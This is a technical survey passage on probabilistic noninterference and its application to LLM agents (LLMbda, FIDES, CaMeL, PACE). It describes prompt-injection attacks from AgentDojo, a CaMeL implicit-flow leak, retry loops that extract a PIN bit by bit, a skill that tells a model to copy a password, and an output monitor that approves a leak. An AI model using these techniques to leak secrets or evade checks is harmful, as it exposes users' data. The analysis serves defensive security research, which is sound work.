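In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call such requirements hyperproperties. They apply to the whole set of runs. A limit on the average response time is one example, because a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast. Other rules apply to each run separately, such as "never write to the network after reading a file", and a single run that breaks this rule proves that the system breaks it.

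Both versions of noninterference are hyperproperties, but they have different logical forms:

- Possibilistic: for all runs t₁ and t₂, there exists a run t₃ with the secret inputs of t₁ and the public events of t₂.
- Probabilistic: for all starting states s₁ and s₂ that differ only in secrets, and every public record o, Σ P(t | s₁) = Σ P(t | s₂), where each sum covers all runs t that look like o to the observer.

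The possibilistic version requires that a run t₃ exist, so no finite number of observed runs can refute it, because t₃ might still turn up. If the system has finitely many states, a finite set of runs, together with their exact probabilities, is enough to prove a violation of the probabilistic version. With infinitely many states, a sum may have infinitely many terms, and the missing ones could make up the difference. A tester usually sees only the runs, not their probabilities, so, as Li and colleagues point out, a finite sample can never conclusively prove that two distributions differ.

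### Running two copies

For deterministic programs, self-composition reduces noninterference to a property of single runs of a combined program. The combined program runs the original program P, then a copy P′ with every variable renamed. P satisfies noninterference if, whenever the public variables of the two copies start out equal, they also end up equal, whatever the secrets are. An ordinary program verifier can check this. Clarkson and Schneider generalize the method by proving that if k runs are always enough to show a violation of a property, a verifier can check that property on k copies running side by side.

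This does not work directly for randomized programs. Two copies of a program that ignores its secret and outputs a coin toss will often give different results without violating noninterference. We have to compare the probabilities of the results instead.

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, introduce a logic for such comparisons. In their example, one thread counts a secret number x down to zero and then sets the public variable y to 2, while a second thread sets y to 1. A fair coin decides which thread takes each step. For y to end as 1, the first thread must take all of its 2x + 2 steps before the second takes its only step, so

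P(y ends as 1 | x) = 1/4ˣ⁺¹.

This probability is 1/4 for x = 0 and 1/4,096 for x = 5. The logic has a formula requiring the probability to be the same for any two values of x, and an algorithm can check that formula on any finite Markov chain. The running time is polynomial in the number of states, but two copies of a 1,000-state chain already have a million pairs of states.

The same work also gives a general formula for probabilistic noninterference, but the formula is stricter than the definition used here. It compares the copies at every step, even though they toss their coins independently. Suppose a system tosses a hidden coin and shows the result one step later. If one copy gets heads and the other tails, their next outputs have different probabilities, so the system doesn't satisfy the formula even though it has leaked nothing.

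### Comparing finite systems

Suppose that a system has finitely many states and that each step emits a visible label and moves to another state. Ignoring the probabilities gives a nondeterministic automaton. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer showed in the 1970s that deciding whether two such automata have the same set of outputs is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. With the probabilities included, the system is a labelled Markov chain, and an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether two chains have the same output distribution. Equality of output distributions is therefore easier to check than equality of output sets, even though it is the stronger property.

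The reason is that probabilities obey linear equations. For each sequence of labels w, let v_w be the list of n numbers that gives, for each state q, the probability that a run from q begins with w. If a secret starts the system in state q with probability μ(q), then

P(w | secret) = Σ μ(q) · v_w(q), summing over all states q.

At most n of these lists can be linearly independent, and every other list is a weighted sum of those. If two secrets give the same results on the independent lists, they therefore give the same results on all of them. The algorithm starts with the list for the empty sequence, which is all ones, and adds each possible label to the front of the sequence. It keeps a new list only if it is not a weighted sum of the ones already kept, and repeats the step for each kept list's sequence until there are no new lists to keep.

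For example, suppose that secret 0 starts a system in state C, and secret 1 starts it in state A or B with probability 1/2 each. The first label is *a* with probability 0.5 from C, 0.75 from A and 0.25 from B, and otherwise it is *b*. After that, the system is always in C. In the order C, A, B, the list for the empty sequence is (1, 1, 1), and the list for *a* is (0.5, 0.75, 0.25). The list for *b* is the first list minus the second. The list for every longer sequence is a multiple of the list for *a* or *b*, so only the first two lists need checking. Secret 0 gives 1 and 0.5, and secret 1 gives 1 and ½ · 0.75 + ½ · 0.25 = 0.5, so the two secrets produce every output sequence, of any length, with the same probability.

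No such shortcut is known for sets. After each label, a checker has to track the set of states the automaton could be in, and n states have 2ⁿ subsets. With 100 states, that is about 10³⁰ subsets, while the shortcut for lists needs at most 100 lists.

In *Comparing Labelled Markov Decision Processes*, Kiefer and Tang (2020) trace this linear method back to Marcel-Paul Schützenberger. Wen-Guey Tzeng published a well-known version in 1992. Kiefer and Tang also note that systems with equal output distributions need not be bisimilar. In the example, C is not bisimilar to A or B because their first labels have different probabilities, so a proof by bisimulation would fail. Bisimulation is still useful in practice because computers can find bisimilar states quickly, and the verification tools PRISM and Storm rely on this.

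### Allowing a small difference

A designer who accepts approximate noninterference must check that the total variation distance is at most a limit δ. This is much harder than checking equality. *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models* (Kiefer, 2018) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of labelled Markov chains, whether their distance exceeds a given threshold.

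Computing the distance requires the set of all outputs that are more probable under one secret than under the other, and a chain with loops may have infinitely many outputs. Kiefer's proof uses machines that read a word and accept it with some probability. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it accepts some word with probability above 1/2. Kiefer turns each machine into two chains whose distance has a known value if no such word exists and a larger value otherwise. An algorithm for the threshold question could therefore decide whether such a word exists, which is impossible.

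This matters less in practice because Chen and Kiefer (2014), in *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains*, give an algorithm that approximates the distance as closely as desired. If the limit is 0.01 and the algorithm places the distance between 0.0098 and 0.0099, the distance is below the limit. Close enough approximations will show whether the distance is above or below the limit, except possibly when the two are exactly equal.

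The more serious obstacle is running time. Kiefer shows that approximating the distance is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a difficult combinatorial puzzle. This holds even for chains without loops, which have finitely many outputs. However, Chen and Kiefer's algorithm decides in polynomial time whether the distance is exactly 1.

### Adding open choices

When a system also contains open choices, we have to compare the secrets under every scheduler that might make those choices. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which always picking one action reveals whether the secret is positive, but always picking the other reveals nothing. The paper extends HyperPCTL to such systems and shows that no algorithm can check every formula if schedulers may remember the past and make random choices.

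Checking becomes possible if schedulers are deterministic and memoryless, meaning they always make the same choice in a given state. But a system with 100 states and two options in each has 2¹⁰⁰ such schedulers, and checking a formula about all of them is coNP-complete in general. Kiefer and Tang avoid searching through the schedulers when checking only whether two secrets have equal output distributions. They extend the method of independent lists to all memoryless schedulers, including those that choose randomly, and it still runs in polynomial time.

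Finding a safe scheduler is harder than ruling out unsafe ones. Deciding whether some memoryless scheduler makes the two distributions equal is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. *Trace Refinement in Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (2015) shows that no algorithm can decide whether some scheduler makes a system match a given Markov chain when schedulers can use memory.

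A check that covers only memoryless schedulers can miss leaks. Suppose a system reads a secret bit x, erases it and then makes an open choice between y = 0 and y = 1. A memoryless scheduler must choose y the same way whatever x was, but a scheduler that remembers x can leak it by setting y to x. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) gives methods that can prove or refute some properties for schedulers with memory, though its logic is also undecidable in general.

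### Proofs about programs

For programs with unlimited memory, neither version of noninterference is decidable. Let Q be any program that doesn't use x or y, and consider "run Q; set y to x". This program leaks x exactly when Q halts, so an algorithm that could always detect the leak would solve the halting problem. An automatic check that always gives an answer must therefore reject some secure programs, as the type systems for threads do, or accept some insecure ones.

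Hoang and colleagues found proofs about sets easier to automate than proofs about probabilities. This seems to contradict the results for finite systems, but the two approaches describe a system differently. Polynomial time in the number of states is little help for a program with a 100-bit variable, which already has at least 2¹⁰⁰ states. A proof tool such as Rodin instead uses formulas that cover all the values at once. It handles statements like "every value in this set is also in that one" well, while a probabilistic proof also has to show that sums of real numbers are equal.

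The PSPACE result concerns the worst case, and the protocols that Hoang and colleagues verified have a regular structure. Besides the retrieval protocol, they automated their earlier hand proof for the dining cryptographers. They then used their promotion theorem to add the probabilities.

Direct proofs about probabilities are possible too. Popescu and colleagues proved in Isabelle that if a program's text follows certain simple rules, the program satisfies a form of bisimulation, which in turn implies that its public results have equal distributions. The rules let a developer check a program piece by piece, without listing its states.

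Combining the pieces does not always preserve the strictest form of bisimulation in this work when finished threads drop out. This case led Smith to assume that finished threads keep taking turns. Popescu and colleagues handle it with a weaker form of bisimulation, in which one copy may pause while the other takes a step.

### Language models with known weights

A language model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so in principle a computer could compare the distributions for two secrets exactly. Anyone with the weights can also compute the probability of any given text. But with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are

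150,000¹⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁵¹

sequences of just ten tokens. The context acts as the state, so the number of states is just as large, and an algorithm that is fast for small Markov chains is useless here.

Showing a violation of exact equality is easy. If the first token has different probabilities under two secrets, the distributions of whole texts differ too, so running the model once for each secret is enough. (The auditor has to make sure that the difference does not come from rounding.)

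It is also possible to estimate the size of the difference without listing every text. Let P be the distribution of texts under one secret and Q the distribution under another. The total variation distance is

TV(P, Q) = Σ max(0, P(o) − Q(o)) = Σ P(o) · max(0, 1 − Q(o)/P(o)), where both sums are over all texts o with P(o) > 0.

The last sum is an average over texts drawn from P, so an auditor can estimate it by generating texts under the first secret, computing the probability of each under both secrets and averaging max(0, 1 − Q/P). In the earlier example with contexts A and B, max(0, 1 − Q/P) is 0 for token 1 and about 0.128 for tokens 2 and 3. Context A produces token 2 or 3 with probability 0.335, so the average approaches 0.335 · 0.128, or 0.043, the distance calculated before.

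Each number lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With 95% confidence, the true distance is at most

average over N texts + √(ln 20 / (2N)).

For N = 10,000 the second term is 0.012, however long the texts are. But the method requires the exact probabilities the sampler used, and the observer's text must be the model's whole output. If the model hides its reasoning, the auditor can only bound the distance for the answer and reasoning together, which may be much larger than the distance for the answer alone.

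Such a result covers one prompt and two secrets. To cover all four-digit PINs, the auditor can compare every PIN with one reference PIN. Each of the 9,999 comparisons needs a stricter error limit to keep the chance of a mistake in any of them below 5%. About 41,000 texts generated under the reference PIN are enough for the same margin of 0.012, but the auditor must compute the probability of each text under all 10,000 PINs. If no PIN's output distribution is more than δ from the reference PIN's, no two PINs' distributions are more than 2δ apart.

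### Auditing from text alone

Without the weights or token probabilities, an auditor can only sample replies and count how often an event occurs. Suppose that 12% of 10,000 replies contain the digit 7 under one secret and 10% of 10,000 do under another. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points. The distance is at least as large as the difference in probability of any one event, so this is good evidence that the distance is at least 0.011. The auditor must choose the event before seeing these replies, because a search through thousands of events would find large differences by chance.

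A small difference for one event does not limit the distance, because another event may differ more. If the service can only answer "yes" or "no", there is no other event to check, so the audit does limit the distance. With long texts, the audit can fail completely. Suppose someone secretly divides the 6 × 10⁵¹ ten-token sequences at random into two equal halves. In a secure system, the model draws uniformly from the first half under both secrets. In an insecure one, it draws uniformly from the first half under one secret and from the second half under the other. An observer who knows the division learns the insecure system's secret from one text. An auditor who does not know it sees only different texts from either system until one repeats, which takes nearly 10²⁶ draws.

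What the auditor can limit is the success of a particular attack. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, use a standard method of this kind for tools such as detectors of personal data. If a tool fails k times in N independent trials, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit u is the failure probability at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability only α. For k = 0, this means

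(1 − u)ᴺ = α.

With α = 0.05, observing no failures in 1,000 trials gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure probability. More trials without failures lower this limit but never bring it to zero. For the service that prints "error" once in a billion times, a million replies have only about a 0.1% chance of including an "error".

The limit also holds only if the trials are representative. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot influence how often their tools fail, and leave testing that assumption to others. With a language model, the observer often chooses the prompt. Fairoze and colleagues' series of questions recovered nearly twice as many of Claude Opus 4.6's four-digit codes as fixed prompts did, so an audit using only the fixed prompts would have understated the risk.

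Random sampling of secrets has a similar weakness. If an attack fails on 299 randomly chosen secrets, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it would succeed on less than about 1% of all possible secrets. For four-digit PINs, the attack could still succeed on nearly 100 of the 10,000.

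## How can a system built around a language model guarantee noninterference?

An auditor who sees only a model's replies can't rule out that they depend on a secret in its context. A designer can avoid the problem by keeping the secret out of the context. If the context c is the same for every secret, then

P(o | s) = P(o | c) = P(o | s′) for all secrets s and s′ and every output o.

This holds for any model, however it behaves, provided that the secret did not affect its training. It also holds for a series of calls. If the second context contains only c and the first output, then

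P(o₁, o₂ | s) = P(o₁ | c) · P(o₂ | c, o₁),

and neither factor depends on s. Nobody has to measure the small shifts that let observers recover PINs from lists of random numbers. The guarantee comes from the ordinary program that decides what enters each context.

That program has to track everything the secret has influenced, not just copies of the secret. Suppose it adds the word "urgent" to the context only if a customer's secret bank balance is below zero. The context then depends on the balance, even though the balance itself never enters the context.

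Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern (2023) is an early design with separate contexts. One model plans and calls tools, while a second, quarantined model reads outside data and can't call tools. As *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains, this keeps untrusted data out of the planner's context. Willison designed the pattern against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the model will read, but the same separation can keep secrets out of a context.

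### Labelled values and conversations

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) builds the tracking into a small programming language called LLMbda. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language built from functions. Labels can mark data as secret, untrusted or both, but only the secret label matters for confidentiality.

Every value has a label that marks whether it is secret, and any value a program computes from a secret is also secret. If the program branches on a secret, everything it computes inside the branch becomes secret too. For example, "if pin > 5000 then 1 else 0" gives a secret result, although the program doesn't compute the 1 or the 0 from the PIN.

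A conversation is the list of prompts and responses so far, and it has a single label. It becomes secret as soon as the program adds a secret message. Programs work with conversations through four commands:

- "send" adds a prompt.
- "recv" draws a response r with probability M(r | c), where c is the whole conversation, and adds it. The response gets the conversation's label. If it contains code, the program can run it, but everything the code computes gets at least that label.
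- "fork" runs part of the program on a copy of the conversation and then restores the original. The result keeps its label.
- "clear" empties the conversation and makes it public, unless the program is inside a secret branch.

Another command, "assert", stops the run if a value has a label the policy does not allow. A tool that sends email can use it to reject secret text.

Suppose an agent must summarise a medical record and also write a public announcement. The program forks the conversation, clears the copy, sends it the record and asks for a summary, which is secret. When the fork ends, the main conversation does not contain the record, so an announcement written there is public. If the program adds the summary to the main conversation first, the announcement becomes secret and the email tool rejects it.

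LLMbda does not let a program change a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a program tells the model to remember "x = false", sends "Set x = true" if a secret bit is true, and then asks for x. When the bit is true, LLMbda stops the run at the second message. Marking the conversation as secret at that point would not be enough, because the program skips the branch when the bit is false. The conversation would stay public, and the answer "false" would reveal the bit.

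Stopping the run reveals something too, since the program finishes only if the bit is false. LLMbda's theorem allows this kind of leak.

### The theorem

Let μ_s(o) be the probability that the program finishes with the public result o when the secret is s. The probability of one run is the product of the probabilities of its responses, and μ_s(o) is the sum of the probabilities of all runs that end with o. For a fixed s, the sum of μ_s(o) over all o may be less than 1, because some runs never finish and a failed check stops others.

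Garby and colleagues call their property termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. It requires that, for any two starting states that differ only in secrets, there is a function ω with

μ_s(o) ≤ ω(o) and μ_s′(o) ≤ ω(o) for every o, and Σ ω(o) ≤ 1.

In words, the two distributions could become equal if some of the unfinished runs finished. The smallest possible ω takes the larger of the two probabilities for each output, so the condition is equivalent to

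Σ max(μ_s(o), μ_s′(o)) ≤ 1, summing over all outputs o.

| Secret | Output a | Output b | Does not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Secrets 0 and 1 meet the condition, because the larger probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1. Secrets 0 and 2 do not, because the larger probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, which add up to 1.3.

Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish. This comparison would reject secrets 0 and 1, since a finished run under secret 1 outputs *a* with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. But the secret may only have stopped some runs that would otherwise have output *b*, which a termination-insensitive definition should allow.

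If the program always finishes, the theorem gives ordinary probabilistic noninterference, because each distribution then sums to 1 and never exceeds ω, which sums to at most 1, so both distributions must equal ω. If the program might not finish, the difference between the two distributions of finished results, ½ · Σ |μ_s(o) − μ_s′(o)|, is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. For secrets 0 and 1, the difference and the average are both 0.1. The total variation distance is 0.2 for an observer who also notices unfinished runs.

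Garby and colleagues argue that the guarantee has to be probabilistic because language models are random. A possibilistic guarantee would be nearly useless, since a model with plain sampling always satisfies it.

The theorem covers every LLMbda program, including programs that run code written by the model, and it assumes nothing about how the model chooses its responses. The proof replaces the program's normal execution with one that skips each computation as soon as its label becomes secret and returns an empty value instead. This simplified execution has three properties:

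- It produces each public result at least as often as the real one, because it skips computations that might never finish.
- Its results have the same distribution for every secret, because it never uses one.
- Its probabilities add up to at most 1.

Its distribution can therefore serve as ω. Smith and Rafael Alpízar had used a similar argument for programs with coin tosses, but they removed the secret parts from the program's text before the run. That isn't possible when the model writes some of the code during the run.

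### The interpreter and the benchmark

A proof about a language doesn't automatically apply to the software that runs it. Garby and colleagues therefore wrote the LLMbda interpreter in the proof assistant Lean and proved that it behaves as the theorem assumes. They treat the model as a table that lists an answer for every possible conversation at every call. Once the table is fixed, the interpreter is deterministic. If each answer r to a conversation c is drawn independently with probability M(r | c), the interpreter's results have exactly the distribution that the language's rules define.

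In one example, a program prompts the model twice to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3, then counts the heads. Under the rules, the count is 0 with probability 0.49, 1 with probability 0.42 and 2 with probability 0.09. Given a random book, the interpreter produces these counts with the same probabilities.

In practice, the interpreter sends each conversation over the network to a real model. Lean can't inspect that model, so the result relies on the assumption that the model's response probabilities depend only on the conversation. A service that adds its own memory of a user's earlier conversations would violate this assumption, because "clear" could not remove what the service had stored.

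Garby and colleagues also built an agent in LLMbda and tested it on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. They combined 16 tasks with 9 attacks and ran each pair three times with each of three models. The agent resisted all but 2 of the 1,296 attacks. In 873 of these runs, the attack needed a tool call or file that the agent's plan would never include, so the other 423 are a harder test. Both successful attacks came from the same pair, in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill as described in a file and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

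Most of the attacks try to trigger an unwanted payment, so these figures mainly measure whether untrusted text can control the agent's actions, not whether secrets leak. The agent may also mark some untrusted data as trusted, which is how the two attacks succeeded. A version of the theorem shows that this relabelling cannot expose secrets. An agent with constant label checks can still be useful. Without attacks, this one completed 65% to 75% of its tasks, depending on the model.

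### What FIDES and CaMeL leave untracked

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent that also labels its data. It stores secret tool results in variables, so the planning model sees only a variable's name and can pass the contents to another tool without reading them.

The FIDES theorem covers one fixed loop, in which the agent queries the model, checks the policy, calls a tool and repeats. Costa and colleagues prove that this loop satisfies explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference, although Garby and colleagues call the result a noninterference theorem. Let g be the combined effect of a particular sequence of steps on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that whenever d₁ and d₂ contain the same public data, g(d₁) and g(d₂) do too. Because g is the same in both cases, the definition does not cover what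 an observer learns from the agent's choice of steps.

Suppose an agent reads a confidential document and then calls one of two tools depending on its contents, and outsiders can see which tool it calls. If neither call passes on any of the document, each sequence of steps satisfies explicit secrecy, but the choice of tool still reveals something about the document. Explicit secrecy also treats the model as deterministic, so it does not compare how often the agent chooses each tool.

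Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because they consider noninterference too restrictive. In their loop, noninterference would essentially forbid calling a tool that may write public data after calling one that may read secret data. LLMbda can allow such calls if the secret stays inside a fork and does not affect what the program does next. It still blocks a public action that depends on the secret.

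*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a more flexible system than FIDES. CaMeL's planning model writes a new program in a restricted form of Python for each request, and an interpreter tracks where the program's data came from. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and its developers call a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for future work.

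Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL labels a variable only if the program actually changes it. This allows a leak that computer scientists have known about since the 1970s. The following program sends an email only if the user's secret balance is high:

1. Set "rich" and "tmp" to true.
2. If the balance is above a threshold, set "tmp" to false.
3. If "tmp" is true, set "rich" to false.
4. If "rich" is true, send the email.

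| Balance | "tmp" after step 2 | "rich" after step 3 | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | False, secret | True, public | Sent |
| Not above it | True, public | False, public | Not sent |

When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment in step 3, so CaMeL never marks "rich" as secret. When the balance is low, the program skips the assignment in step 2, so "tmp" stays public and "rich" does too. In both cases, "rich" is labeled public even though it reveals whether the balance is high.

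CaMeL also runs its interpreter inside an ordinary Python loop that tries again after a failure. The loop is outside the tracked program, so it can use the fact that a secret caused a failure without any label recording this. Whether one run fails reveals at most one bit, but a loop can repeat the test for every bit of the secret, and fourteen repetitions are enough for a four-digit PIN. The LLMbda agent instead corrects its plan during a practice phase with artificial data, so those errors reveal nothing about the user's real data.

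*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also attributes part of the difficulty to Python, where an error can redirect a program and the types of values can change while it runs. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

### Why inspection before deployment may not be enough

Li and colleagues study whether a developer can inspect an agent's components in advance and then run them without checks. These components include skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code. The study judges them by δ-approximate noninterference, applied to everything that leaves the system.

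Two versions of a skill for sending email can have identical code, which sends whatever text the model supplies, but different written instructions. One version tells the model to use a fixed template, while the other tells it to copy a password from its context. Someone who inspects only the code cannot tell the two versions apart.

Li and colleagues prove a general result about such cases. A reviewer decides, before deployment, whether a particular exit from the system, such as outgoing email, can do without checks while the agent runs. Two conditions must hold:

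- The reviewer's method gives the same verdict on a safe version and a leaking one.
- An attacker can find a context in which the leaking version exceeds the limit δ at that exit.

A reviewer who gets the same verdict on both versions will treat them the same way, so removing the checks for the safe version would also remove them for the leaking one. A reviewer who never lets a component exceed the limit must therefore keep the checks for both.

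The result does not apply if the evidence distinguishes the two versions. For example, a reviewer could approve code that sends the same text at the same point in every run. Reading the instructions can also help, but an attacker may find a rewording that changes their meaning without changing the reviewer's verdict.

If the password were in the conversation, LLMbda would reject the email from both versions because the model's text would be secret. To send the harmless template, the program would have to request it in a conversation without the password.

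Li and colleagues' own system, PACE, checks each tool call just before it runs. It looks for recorded paths from protected data to the call and compares the call's effects with what the user authorised. It can detect a secret in some common encodings, but not if the model paraphrases it or splits it into short pieces. An observer may also learn something from a refusal. Li and colleagues therefore do not prove such a limit for PACE for any value of δ.

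They tested PACE against a search for successful attacks on 30 targets. The search succeeded on 21 targets without a defence and on none with PACE, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 11% on the search's success rate against PACE. This result is evidence about unwanted actions, but it does not bound what an observer can infer. The version they tested can restore calls that the path check has blocked, so it lacks some of the guarantees they prove for the stricter version.

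### Endings, timing and shared hardware

LLMbda's theorem compares the results of finished runs. If a run fails for some secrets but not for others, an observer who notices the failure can learn up to one bit. A user who restarts a failed agent can turn this into a larger leak, as CaMeL's loop does, because the restarts happen outside the program that the theorem covers. Li and colleagues' criterion avoids the issue by assuming that every run ends.

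The theorem also does not cover timing. In the medical record example, a longer record may take the model longer to summarise. The announcement that follows has the same distribution whatever the record contains, but an observer could estimate the record's length from when the announcement appears. Costa and colleagues likewise exclude timing and the length of network packets from their model.

Shared hardware can violate the assumption that a response depends only on its own conversation, as the experiments on batches showed. If one agent's request contains a secret and another's does not, the labels keep the two conversations apart, but the server may still process them in the same batch.

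The theorem also takes the initial labels as given. If a developer forgets to mark a file as secret, LLMbda treats its contents as public. Garby and colleagues also assume that all the data sources are part of the LLMbda program, whereas a real agent uses external tools that may pass information to one another without labels.

### Tasks that need the secret

Some tasks use secret data that the planning model doesn't need to read. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send the top three emails in their mailbox to someone as a message. The planner can pass the variable that holds the emails to the messaging tool. The recipient sees the emails, as the user intended, but the planner's choices do not depend on their contents. If the user wants a summary instead, a quarantined model can write one and store it in another variable.

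Other tasks require a visible decision based on the secret, such as accepting an invitation only if a private calendar is free. The reply must depend on the calendar, so no system can complete this task and also satisfy noninterference for everything in the calendar. For this reason, strict rules can make an agent much less useful. In Garby and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.2, turning on CaMeL's policy checks reduced completed banking tasks from 32 to 18 out of 48.

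One option is to release only a small answer. FIDES can restrict a quarantined model's output to yes or no, which carries at most one bit, and a policy can then release that answer. The one-bit limit applies to each answer, so the designer must also limit how many questions the agent may ask.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that uses a separate model call to check outputs before release. This call receives the protected records and the proposed output, and should approve the output only if its meaning is unrelated to the records. The paper's confidentiality theorem relies on every outgoing action going through this check. But a list of random numbers can reveal a PIN without being obviously related to it in meaning, so the check could approve a leak even if it classifies the meaning correctly.

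A designer can also remove the secret with a redaction tool and allow for occasional failures. Suppose that the tool fails with probability at most u for every secret, and that a successful redaction leaves the same text whatever the secret was. With probability at least 1 − u, the output then comes from a single distribution Q that does not depend on the secret, so

P(o | s) ≥ (1 − u) · Q(o) for every secret s and every output o.

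The distributions for any two secrets therefore overlap by at least 1 − u, so the total variation distance between them is at most u. A tool that replaces each digit with a star fails the second condition if secrets differ in length, because the number of stars reveals the length.

When an agent uses several such tools, their failures may be related. Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate upper limits on the risk that hold however the failures are correlated. In one example, a classifier gives two messages probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of containing sensitive information. A monitor that blocks only messages above 0.5 would let both through. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one message is sensitive would be about 0.59; otherwise it could be as high as 0.70.
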